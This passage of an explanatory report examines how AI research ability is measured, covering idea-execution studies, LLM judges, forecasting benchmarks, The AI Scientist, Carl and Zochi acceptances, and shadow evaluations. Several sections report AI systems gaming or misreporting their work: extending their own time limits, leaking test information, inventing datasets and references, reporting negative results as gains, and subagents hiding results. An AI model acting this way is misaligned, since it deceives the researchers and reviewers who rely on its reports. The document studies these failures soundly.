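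The ratings were also unreliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 71.9% for ICLR papers. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well even if it would be very hard to carry out.

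### Researchers carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how well the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. The AI had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19, but the researchers did not know which kind they had. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing the source of the ideas.

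| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score for AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, against 0.63 for human ideas. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it compares each idea with its own earlier score, so initial differences in quality between ideas matter less.

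The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. People who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and gave high marks on that basis. Once there were results, almost every reviewer took them into account, and reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI proposals were also less realistic about what could be done in a three-month project. Six called for recruiting people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's answers, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

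The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but the study does not establish that they were better. When each project counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant. When each review counts separately, human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But that calculation treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent evidence, which overstates the certainty of the result. Si and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the two groups' final scores would differ, and they concluded that they had too little data to confirm it.

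Chance could also explain some of the fall. The AI ideas in this study started at 6.00 for effectiveness, while the two full groups of AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. Each idea had only two to four reviews, so some of the 24 AI ideas had probably been scored by generous reviewers, and new reviewers would tend to score them lower. The human ideas started slightly below their average, at 4.83 against 5.10. Even if both groups had returned to their averages, this would explain less than 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls in effectiveness.

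Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. Si and colleagues had good reason to forbid changes to the method, since otherwise they would have been testing the researchers' ideas too. They therefore measured how good each idea was as first written, but an idea that fails in that form may still lead a researcher to a better one.

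The model that generated the AI ideas dates from June 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about the models of late 2026 or other kinds of research. The warning about ratings is more likely to remain valid. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. A forecast about useful ideas should therefore depend on what happens when people carry them out. This is expensive, since at the study's rates of pay, the 43 researchers and their reviewers cost about $120,000, not counting computing.

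### AI judges

The cheapest substitute is to have a language model rate the ideas. This worked badly in 2024, when Si and colleagues tried several AI judges on the ideas from their rating study. The best judge, a tournament ranker built on Claude, agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and two others did worse than chance. The same ranker had done better on conference papers, picking the accepted ones 71.4% of the time. One possible reason is that those papers were public, so some may have been in Claude's training data.

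*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a more specific fault in newer judges. The study tested them on research questions, which are easier to judge than full ideas because they do not yet specify a method. Its test, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 published computer-science papers. A model reads the earlier work behind a paper and writes five questions. Judges then compare the best of the five with the question the paper addressed.

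On 50 of these comparisons, two human experts and two AI judges rated which question was less obvious. The experts did not know the source of each question. One AI judge preferred the question from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 82% of cases, and the other in 52%. One expert preferred the authors' question in 78% of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14%, while the other preferred the authors' in 56% and GPT-5.5's in 38%. The experts said that many of the AI questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the papers the model had just read.

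The design explains part of the AI judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them with some random error, one of the model's five would get the top score about 83% of the time. But the experts also saw the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, which should have helped it with them too, and they still preferred the authors' questions. Sinhahajari and colleagues took the authors' questions from heavily cited papers, so GPT-5.5 might have done better against questions from ordinary papers.

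The AI judges' verdicts also depend on how they are asked. When the judges scored each question separately, both put a GPT-5.5 question ahead on non-obviousness in 27.2% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49.1%. They did better when asked directly about narrowness. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a question depends heavily on one source, one of the judges gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. Some of the experts' objections can therefore be turned into instructions for an AI judge, but someone has to identify the objections first.

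Liu and colleagues report a more favourable result. In their study, two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared AI systems with one another. A judge that overrates all AI ideas by the same amount can still rank them sensibly, but it will misjudge whether AI has caught up with people. However, *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas by active researchers, found persistent disagreement between the researchers and 14 AI judges, especially about feasibility.

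Li and Chen show how an AI judge can go wrong when it has only the text of an idea. They took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with a rewritten, untested version. The judge preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Ideas that survive experiments have often become more modest along the way, whereas a description of an untested idea can claim any result. This also makes AI judges a poor way to settle a forecast, because if developers train generators to score well with a judge, the scores can rise for years without the ideas becoming more useful.

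### Checking ideas against later papers

Another approach is to give a model only the literature up to some date, ask it for research ideas, and check whether later papers pursued them. This takes little effort because other scientists have already done the research. It is related to the test of whether a competent researcher would spend a month on an idea, since a later paper pursuing the idea suggests that someone did.

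*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) introduces one such test, IdeaForecastBench. It covers 52 topics in 624 rounds, and in each round a model proposes up to five ideas. A program then retrieves later papers that might match, and an AI judge decides whether they do. Qwen2.5, a small model, scored higher than OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower than both. In a separate check, Qwen2.5's forecasts were broader, but it was not possible to tell how much this had raised its score. An idea as broad as "make language models check their own answers" will match some paper in almost any year, so a model may score well only because its ideas are vague.

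*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the papers that most influenced a real paper and has it write that paper's title and abstract. An AI judge scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. A paraphrase of the real abstract gets 10, and a random paper from the same broad category gets 1.27. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could also search the earlier literature, averaged 5.86, only about 1.5 points above the 4.31 that one of the influential papers would score if submitted unchanged.

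Some proposals did much better than average. In one case, the real paper showed that a language model's internal activity contains a signal for whether it can answer a question. The agent proposed looking for such a signal and using it to make the model decline unanswerable questions, and scored 9. But the agent had been given the paper's main influences, which reveal much of what a paper is about. Ajith and colleagues also had models generate a year of imaginary papers, which were less varied and less novel than the real papers of the same period.

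The main objection to all such tests is that they reward predicting what researchers will do, which may differ from what they ought to do. Suppose most researchers in a field will spend next year on a fashionable method, and nobody will try another that would work twice as well. A model that proposes the better method will score lower than one that proposes the fashionable method, because no later work will match its idea. Liu and colleagues also cite Jiang's *HindSight* (2026), which evaluates generated ideas by their future impact. Impact may be a better sign of value than a match, but measuring it would still miss a good idea that nobody takes up.

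This kind of test will also become harder to interpret over the next five years. As researchers take more suggestions from AI, a model's ideas may match later papers because the researchers asked a similar model what to work on. Such a match would reflect AI's influence on the field and would no longer show that the model had anticipated researchers' own ideas.

### Choosing and scoring experiments

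A suggested experiment is easier to check than a whole research idea because researchers can often run it in hours. They can therefore measure whether a model can predict which experiments will succeed, and whether people learn anything from the experiments it suggests.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI research agent improves when a language model chooses which ideas it runs. The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At every step, it wrote 15 candidate changes to its program but could run only one. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, where 1 equals the best published result. The score rose to 0.711 when a language model compared the candidates in pairs and chose a winner, and to 0.729 when the model could first run small pilot experiments. Running every candidate and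 keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the model captured about 42% of the possible gain by reading alone and about 70% by reading with pilots.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Three models proposed and implemented changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the idea and the code, without seeing the result. On the 269 usable ideas, the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranks first would achieve on average 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from the best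 idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

These results are encouraging, but the test was probably easier than real research. Bansal and colleagues asked the models to design half of their ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would vary in both directions. A researcher chooses among ideas that are all meant to help, which are harder to tell apart. All five models also underestimated large changes, which researchers most want to find. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another.

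Bansal and colleagues also had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times. Several of the exceptions were vague ideas that left important choices open. If an idea is specific enough, running it mostly tests the idea rather than the skill of whoever programmed it, at least for small changes to an existing program.

Both studies count an experiment as good if it raises a score, but in much of research a failed experiment can also be valuable if it rules something out. One way to measure this value is to record the researcher's probability that a claim is true before and after each experiment. Once a much larger experiment has settled the claim, one can calculate how much closer to the truth each result moved that probability.

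In the word-problem example, the researcher started at 40% and could train either one copy of the model in each order or ten. Suppose that an agent suggests the small experiment and a colleague the large one, that she does both separately, each time starting from 40%, and that the hypothesis later proves true. Her error, measured as the squared distance between her probability and the truth, was at first

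(1 − 0.40)² = 0.36.

As before, a win for the sorted copy in the agent's experiment moves her to 44% and reduces the error to 0.31, an improvement of 0.05. A clear gap in the colleague's experiment moves her to 92% and reduces the error to 0.01, an improvement of 0.35. But the agent's experiment trained two copies and the colleague's trained twenty, so the agent's looks more efficient, reducing the error by about 0.026 per copy against 0.018.

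The agent was lucky, because even if the hypothesis is true, the sorted copy loses 40% of such contests. A loss would have moved her estimate to 35% and increased her error. To remove the luck, one can average the improvement over all possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely she thought it was at the start. The agent's experiment then has an expected improvement of 0.002 and the colleague's has 0.17, which makes the colleague's about 75 times as informative for ten times the cost.

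A fair comparison of AI and human suggestions would therefore need either this kind of averaging or a long list of experiments, so that good and bad luck cancel out. Researchers would have to run every experiment on both lists, including those they expected to fail, because otherwise the score would partly measure their own choices. The people who state the probabilities should also not know who suggested each experiment. Even then, the score would count only claims written down beforehand, so an experiment that revealed something nobody had thought to ask about would earn no credit.

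## How AI systems write whole papers, and what peer review shows

The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with several universities, is probably the best documented system that writes whole papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and reports how human reviewers judged three of its papers. Nature published this article in March 2026, but the system did not write it.

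### The AI Scientist, phase by phase

People begin by naming a subfield of machine learning. A language model then proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for experiments. It receives its earlier ideas as input when it writes new ones, so many of them are variations. It also searches Semantic Scholar, the literature database that Si and colleagues' generator used, and drops ideas that are too similar to published work. The supplement to a longer version of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), lists the weaknesses of this phase, including that different runs often produce very similar ideas and that the system can miss earlier work on the same idea. But the system once proposed an idea that a human team later developed independently, carried out better and published in the journal Physica D.

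In the second phase, the system runs experiments in one of two modes. In the simpler mode, people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and the system makes up to five planned changes in order. If a change crashes the program, the system gets up to four more attempts. In the open-ended mode, the system writes the program itself and improves it by tree search.

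Suppose the idea is the word-problem experiment. The system writes and runs a program that trains one copy of the model in each order. If the program crashes, the system saves the error message and marks this version as faulty. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs and marks the version as faulty if it finds problems such as unclear labels. The system then chooses several versions to extend in parallel. Sometimes it tries to repair a faulty one. Otherwise GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks the most promising working version based on its results and graphs. Each extension is a new branch, so one might add a second set of problems while another trains both copies for longer.

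The search has four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then changes or removes one component at a time to see which ones matter (an ablation study). After each stage, a language model chooses the best version, and the next stage starts from that version. Each experiment can take up to an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

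Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to favour the lucky ones. The system partly guards against this by repeating experiments with different random starting values and reporting the average and the spread. Repetition does not fix some other problems. When experiments hit their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the program faster. In some language-modelling experiments, it gave the model information about the text the model was supposed to predict, which made the results look far better than they were.

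To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and graphs. It searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. A model then checks that the figures match their captions. According to the supplement, the errors that remain include invented references, invented hardware details, and negative results described as improvements.

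In the last phase, another AI system, the Automated Reviewer, reviews the paper. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the finished PDF and writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It then acts as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviews, and decides whether to accept the paper.

### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers from the open-ended mode for human review at a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller events alongside a main conference, where researchers usually present preliminary work. This one, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invited papers about deep-learning methods that had not worked as hoped. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones.

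One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below the threshold. Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw any paper that passed, because researchers have not agreed on whether or how to publish AI-written papers. The organisers therefore never made a final decision, but they told Lu and colleagues that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it.

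The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. The result therefore shows that the best of the three papers was about as good as an ordinary workshop paper. Three papers are too few to estimate precisely how often the system succeeds, because with one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

People chose which papers to submit but did not change a word of them. For the paper that passed, they picked one of 25 ideas, then one of 8 experimental attempts, then one of 24 write-ups. For another, on recognising crop pests, they started from 136 ideas. Lu and colleagues say they selected for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and matched the idea, and correct formatting. According to Sakana AI, they submitted the three papers they thought were best, taking variety into account.

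Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others, so filtering only saved money. Filtering did not affect how those three were written, but without it someone would have had to find them among the rest. AI may lack that skill, since Si and colleagues' generator was poor at identifying its own best ideas.

The successful paper was about training a neural network to evaluate arithmetic expressions. It added a penalty for large jumps between the network's representations of successive symbols, which was meant to help the network handle unfamiliar combinations. The penalty didn't help, but the reviewers appreciated the analysis of a negative result. They asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked and for tests on more kinds of network.

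The reviewers did not raise the most serious problem, which Lu and colleagues found when they inspected the code. About 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, which makes the results much weaker evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar expressions. The paper also described the penalty so unclearly that readers could think it applied to a different part of the network, and the reviewer who gave the 7 made that mistake. Another reviewer recommended acceptance but chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

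Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves, as if for the main conference. They judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the conference.

### How good the automated reviewer is

Human reviewers are too scarce to grade hundreds of machine-written papers, so Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of their system. They first checked it against past decisions at ICLR. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, averages how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Guessing would score about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training.

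The human comparison comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other's balanced accuracy was also 66%.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
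| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs comparably with people. Its balanced accuracy is comparable, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. Human committees rejected many papers that another committee liked, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Because it is so lenient, its acceptance of a paper is weak evidence that a leading conference would accept it.

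The reviewer's leniency also depends on the wording of its instructions. In a comparison of prompts in the supplement, it accepted 18% of the rejected papers with an added negative instruction and 88% with a positive one. The test data were also flawed, because the accepted papers were final versions, which their authors had been able to improve after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Some of the reviewer's accuracy could therefore come from differences in polish.

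The most important result for forecasting is that papers written with newer models scored higher. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist on models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and scored the papers with the Automated Reviewer. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52). Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments for each paper. With the newest of these models, the average paper approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

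The direction of this trend is believable, since the same models also became better at coding, but its size is harder to interpret. The Automated Reviewer is given only the finished paper, so it cannot distinguish a model that does sounder research from one that describes unsound research more convincingly. It also would not have found the overlap between training and test data.

A newer system appears to write papers well above the workshop borderline. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its papers scored higher on average than papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026, but the scores came from two automated reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The system also had a considerable head start because each task used the problem specification and code of an accepted paper, so human researchers had already found a question that reviewers considered worth publishing. To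 know how much of the apparent lead is real, we would need human reviews and papers on questions that the system chose itself.

### Carl, Zochi and the results of 2026

Two companies announced acceptances at about the same time as Sakana AI. The Autoscience Institute's AI system, Carl, had papers accepted in a short-paper track at ICLR 2025. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) lists the human help. Staff told Carl to continue or stop at certain points, checked and formatted its citations, and copied text to and from models that Carl could not reach automatically. For its first paper, they also helped with the related-work section and refined the language. Autoscience then withdrew the papers to wait for conferences to set rules for AI research.

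Three of Carl's four submissions were accepted, against one of three for The AI Scientist. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that Autoscience also stressed that Carl's papers had passed the final decision stage. Sakana AI replied that the short-paper track had deliberately lower requirements, and that the organisers had accepted Carl's papers even though the reviewers had, on average, recommended rejecting them. Both companies had an interest in being first, but if Sakana AI's description of the reviews is right, the system with the higher acceptance rate had the lower review scores. Autoscience later reported a full-length workshop paper in which people had edited only the citations and formatting.

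Zochi, from the company Intology, has the strongest result at a main conference. According to *Zochi publishes a paper*, a copy of the company's announcement, ACL 2025 accepted Zochi's paper with a final score of 4, in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL is the leading conference on computer processing of language. ACL (2025) accepted about 20% of submissions for the main conference (1,700 of more than 8,300), so this was a much harder test than a workshop.

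Intology says Zochi passed peer review "independently", but its announcement describes substantial human work. People chose the general research area, made the figures, fixed formatting and writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the reply to the reviewers without Zochi. At a main conference, this exchange can affect the decision, and The AI Scientist could not have taken part in it. An earlier version of Zochi's paper had already been reviewed for an ICLR workshop. If the announcement is accurate, Zochi chose the specific question, designed the method and ran the experiments, which is more than most systems have done for a paper at this level.

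Another example involved more human direction. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted a paper for a main-conference talk. The paper, produced with an AI system, extends a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. People verified and edited the manuscript, and they describe the system as a tool.

| System | Venue | Submissions and results | Human help |
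|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | ICLR 2025 workshop | Three submitted, one passed | Set the topic and chose among the outputs |
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshops | Four submitted, three accepted; one later full-length paper | Gave stop or continue signals, handled citations and formatting, helped write the first paper |
| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | One submitted, one accepted | Set the area, made figures, checked results and code, corrected errors, answered reviewers |
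| The Agentic Scientist | ALIFE 2026 main conference | One submitted, one accepted | Directed the research, verified and edited the manuscript |

Some venues now invite papers by AI. The first was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, which required an AI as the main author but allowed human co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and immediately rejected 62 as incomplete. AI reviewers scored the rest, a human expert also assessed each of the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with sample reviews from ICLR as a guide, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025).

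The acceptance rate of 15% was lower than ACL's, but the two aren't comparable because the papers were competing against other AI-led work. *ScientistTwo* had its automated reviewers score papers that Agents4Science had accepted and concluded that earlier systems could not meet the standards of leading conferences. More results of this kind should follow, as a NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on automated research has a separate track for AI-led papers. The workshop's website also describes the AI Scientists Conference, a new venue where AI agents do all the reviewing.

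### What an acceptance measures

Acceptance means that a few reviewers read a paper and, on balance, thought it good enough for that venue. The two-committee experiments show how much depends on which reviewers read it. NeurIPS has run such experiments more than once, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. This may not sound bad. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on

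2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of them. Careful reading therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would produce.

In the 2021 experiment, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, and accepted about one in six of those that the first had rejected. A paper can therefore be accepted by one committee even if most would reject it. Much of the disagreement is probably about middling papers, and committees may agree more often about excellent and terrible ones.

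Reviewers also can't tell much about whether the results are true, because they rarely rerun experiments. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes tests in which the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues gave two research systems, including the second version of The AI Scientist, a task with deliberate errors in the data that made a perfect score impossible. The AI Scientist sometimes reported 95% or 100% accuracy. Both systems seem at times to have invented a dataset, run their analysis on it, and written that they had used the original data.

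A reviewer who sees only the paper has almost no way to catch this. Shah and colleagues also found that the systems chose favourable datasets and reported positive results selectively. Human researchers do these things too, but an AI system can do them in thousands of papers. Shah proposes that journals and conferences inspect the code and the logs of the research process. The graders in a shadow evaluation at least know the question thoroughly, because they have an unpublished paper on it.

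Acceptance is also becoming less of a human judgement. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, that about 21% of the official reviews at ICLR 2026 came entirely from AI. The estimate has not been peer reviewed. If it is roughly right and a paper gets four reviews, the chance that at least one comes entirely from AI is about 61% (1 − 0.79⁴, assuming such reviews are spread at random). *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* also cites research that found higher scores and acceptance rates for papers with AI-assisted reviews. A rising acceptance rate for AI-written papers could therefore partly reflect more lenient reviewing.

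### One acceptance out of how many?

An announcement that a leading conference has accepted a paper by AI means little without the number of papers submitted. Suppose a system writes weak papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance. If its developers submit 20, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 60 submissions, the chance is 95% if the decisions are independent. It is lower if all the papers share the same fault, because reviewers who notice it in one paper will probably notice it in the others.

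The AI Scientist could write all 20 papers for about $300, at about $15 each. Conferences tend to keep their acceptance rates fairly stable. At AAAI, a large AI conference, the rate averaged 20.6% with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the threat that automated agents pose to conferences. If a conference keeps its rate stable while receiving many more weak submissions, it will accept more papers and unintentionally lower its standards.

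Comparing the weak system with a good one whose papers each have a 25% chance of acceptance shows how much the number of submissions matters. That chance is close to the overall acceptance rate at ICML, another leading conference, which accepted 26.6% of 24,661 papers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

If each system submits one paper, an acceptance is five times as likely for the good system as for the weak one, so it is useful evidence. If each submits 20, the good system will almost certainly have at least one accepted, but the weak one will too 64% of the time. If the developers announce only that they had a paper accepted, that announcement is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to come from the good system. If they instead report the full result, and it is exactly one acceptance in 20, that outcome is about 18 times as likely for the weak system,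 which makes it strong evidence that the system is weak.

This problem can arise even if nobody hides anything. If 20 companies each submit one paper with a 5% chance of acceptance, there is again a 64% chance that at least one gets in. A company whose paper is accepted can truthfully say that it submitted only one, and those rejected have nothing to announce. Zochi's acceptance could also have been luck, although its high score makes that less likely.

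Selection can also happen before submission. Autoscience's chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. If people or an AI reviewer choose the best of a hundred drafts, an acceptance shows what the system can do at its best with that kind of filter. This may be enough for a laboratory willing to discard the other 99 drafts, but not for someone who wants to know whether to trust the next one.

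The test of The AI Scientist was strongest in how it limited and reported selection. Lu and colleagues discussed the number of papers with the organisers beforehand, submitted to no other venue, and reported the two failures along with the success. They also published how many ideas, experiments and write-ups they had chosen from. Forecasters can learn more from a modest result reported in this much detail than from a more impressive acceptance without it.

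### Counting AI-written text

Researchers can also measure AI's role in papers by estimating how much of the text it wrote. Detection programs look for patterns typical of language models and apply the same test to every paper in a collection, including those whose authors don't say they used AI. This avoids the bias towards reported successes. However, Scientific American reports that journals and conferences usually lack tools that can reliably detect AI-generated work.

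The effect of a detector's errors is easy to calculate. Suppose it correctly flags a share c of AI-written papers and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. If the true share of AI-written papers is s, the share it flags is

s × c + (1 − s) × f,

which gives s = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and flags 10% of a collection. If it wrongly flags 1% of human papers, the true share of AI-written papers is about 10%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is only about 6%, and almost half of the flagged papers were written by people. Researchers can estimate this false-alarm rate by running the detector on papers from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But the estimate may become too low if people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it. Pangram's figure for ICLR reviews depends on the same two error rates.

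The formula also treats every paper as either wholly human-written or wholly AI-written. Many authors now write a draft and ask a language model to improve it, and detectors may classify the result differently. Sakana AI watermarks all its system's papers, which would identify them as AI-written, but people who want to conceal their use of AI will not add watermarks.

Invented references are a more specific sign of AI writing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 300 papers at ACL conferences that cite works that do not exist. One such citation, in a paper at the main 2025 ACL conference, credits "Y. Zhang and Others" and has an identifier ending in 12345. These papers are probably a small fraction of those that AI helped to write, since careful authors remove such errors. All 300 had passed peer review, which is further evidence of how little reviewers check.

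Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would provide little evidence of who had the idea. Suppose the researcher with the word-problem project does all the work herself, then has a language model improve the English in her draft. A detector might classify the whole paper as AI-written. If an AI agent instead proposed the question and ran the experiments, and she wrote the paper from its notes, the detector would find no AI-written text. Researchers who aren't native English speakers have an especially good reason to have AI rewrite their drafts, so the share of AI-written text could approach 100% in some fields while people still choose every research question.

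Asking authors what the AI did is cruder but more relevant. Agents4Science required authors to fill out a checklist describing how much AI contributed throughout the research process. Their answers depend on honesty and memory, but can show whether the AI had the idea or only corrected the grammar.

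## Open-ended questions graded by experts, and results a machine can check

Acceptance by blind peer reviewers is weak evidence that an AI system can do research. Researchers have therefore also asked experts to grade an AI's answers to questions the experts already know thoroughly, and have given AI systems problems whose solutions a computer can check. In 2026, experts thought poorly of most of the open-ended work they graded, but AI systems solved mathematical problems on which people had made no real progress for a decade or more.

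### Two unpublished papers

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tested it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

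One paper was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits, such as formality or caution, and controlled by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when the model's accuracy fell, even if the data changed in other ways. For example, a hospital might use such a model to predict which patients will need intensive care. The predictions may stay accurate when the hospital starts to treat more young people, but become much worse, without anyone noticing, when a new disease arrives.

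For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 of credits for model use, further credits for graphics processors, and full access to a computer and the web. It could delegate work to subagents (copies of the model) and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

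The agents did all the engineering, which most of the co-authors had not expected. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing folder. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Subagents had done so five times earlier in the work, but the main agent caught every case.

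Even so, the graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

### Five hours of exploration

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failures. The agents misjudged what makes research good enough to publish, responded uncreatively to flaws in their designs, did not abandon dead ends, made poor use of their time and money, and drifted from their instructions.

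In the personality project, these failures built on one another. The agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours of exploration, but it quickly tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. When an early test then failed to support its main claim, the agent turned to a negative finding. It chose five traits by hand and measured them mostly by counting words from fixed lists. But it had trained the model on text typical of each trait, so a rise in those words might only show that the model had copied its training text.

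The agent's AI reviewers noticed the hand-picked traits and questioned the word lists. The agent responded to such criticism mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. By the end of the project, it had used just over a third of its model credits.

On the TabPFN question, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. Instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "proof by example", since six failures do not show that a seventh attempt would fail. The agent's final AI review included the same objection. The paper had gone through ten rounds of review and revision, all ending in "weak reject".

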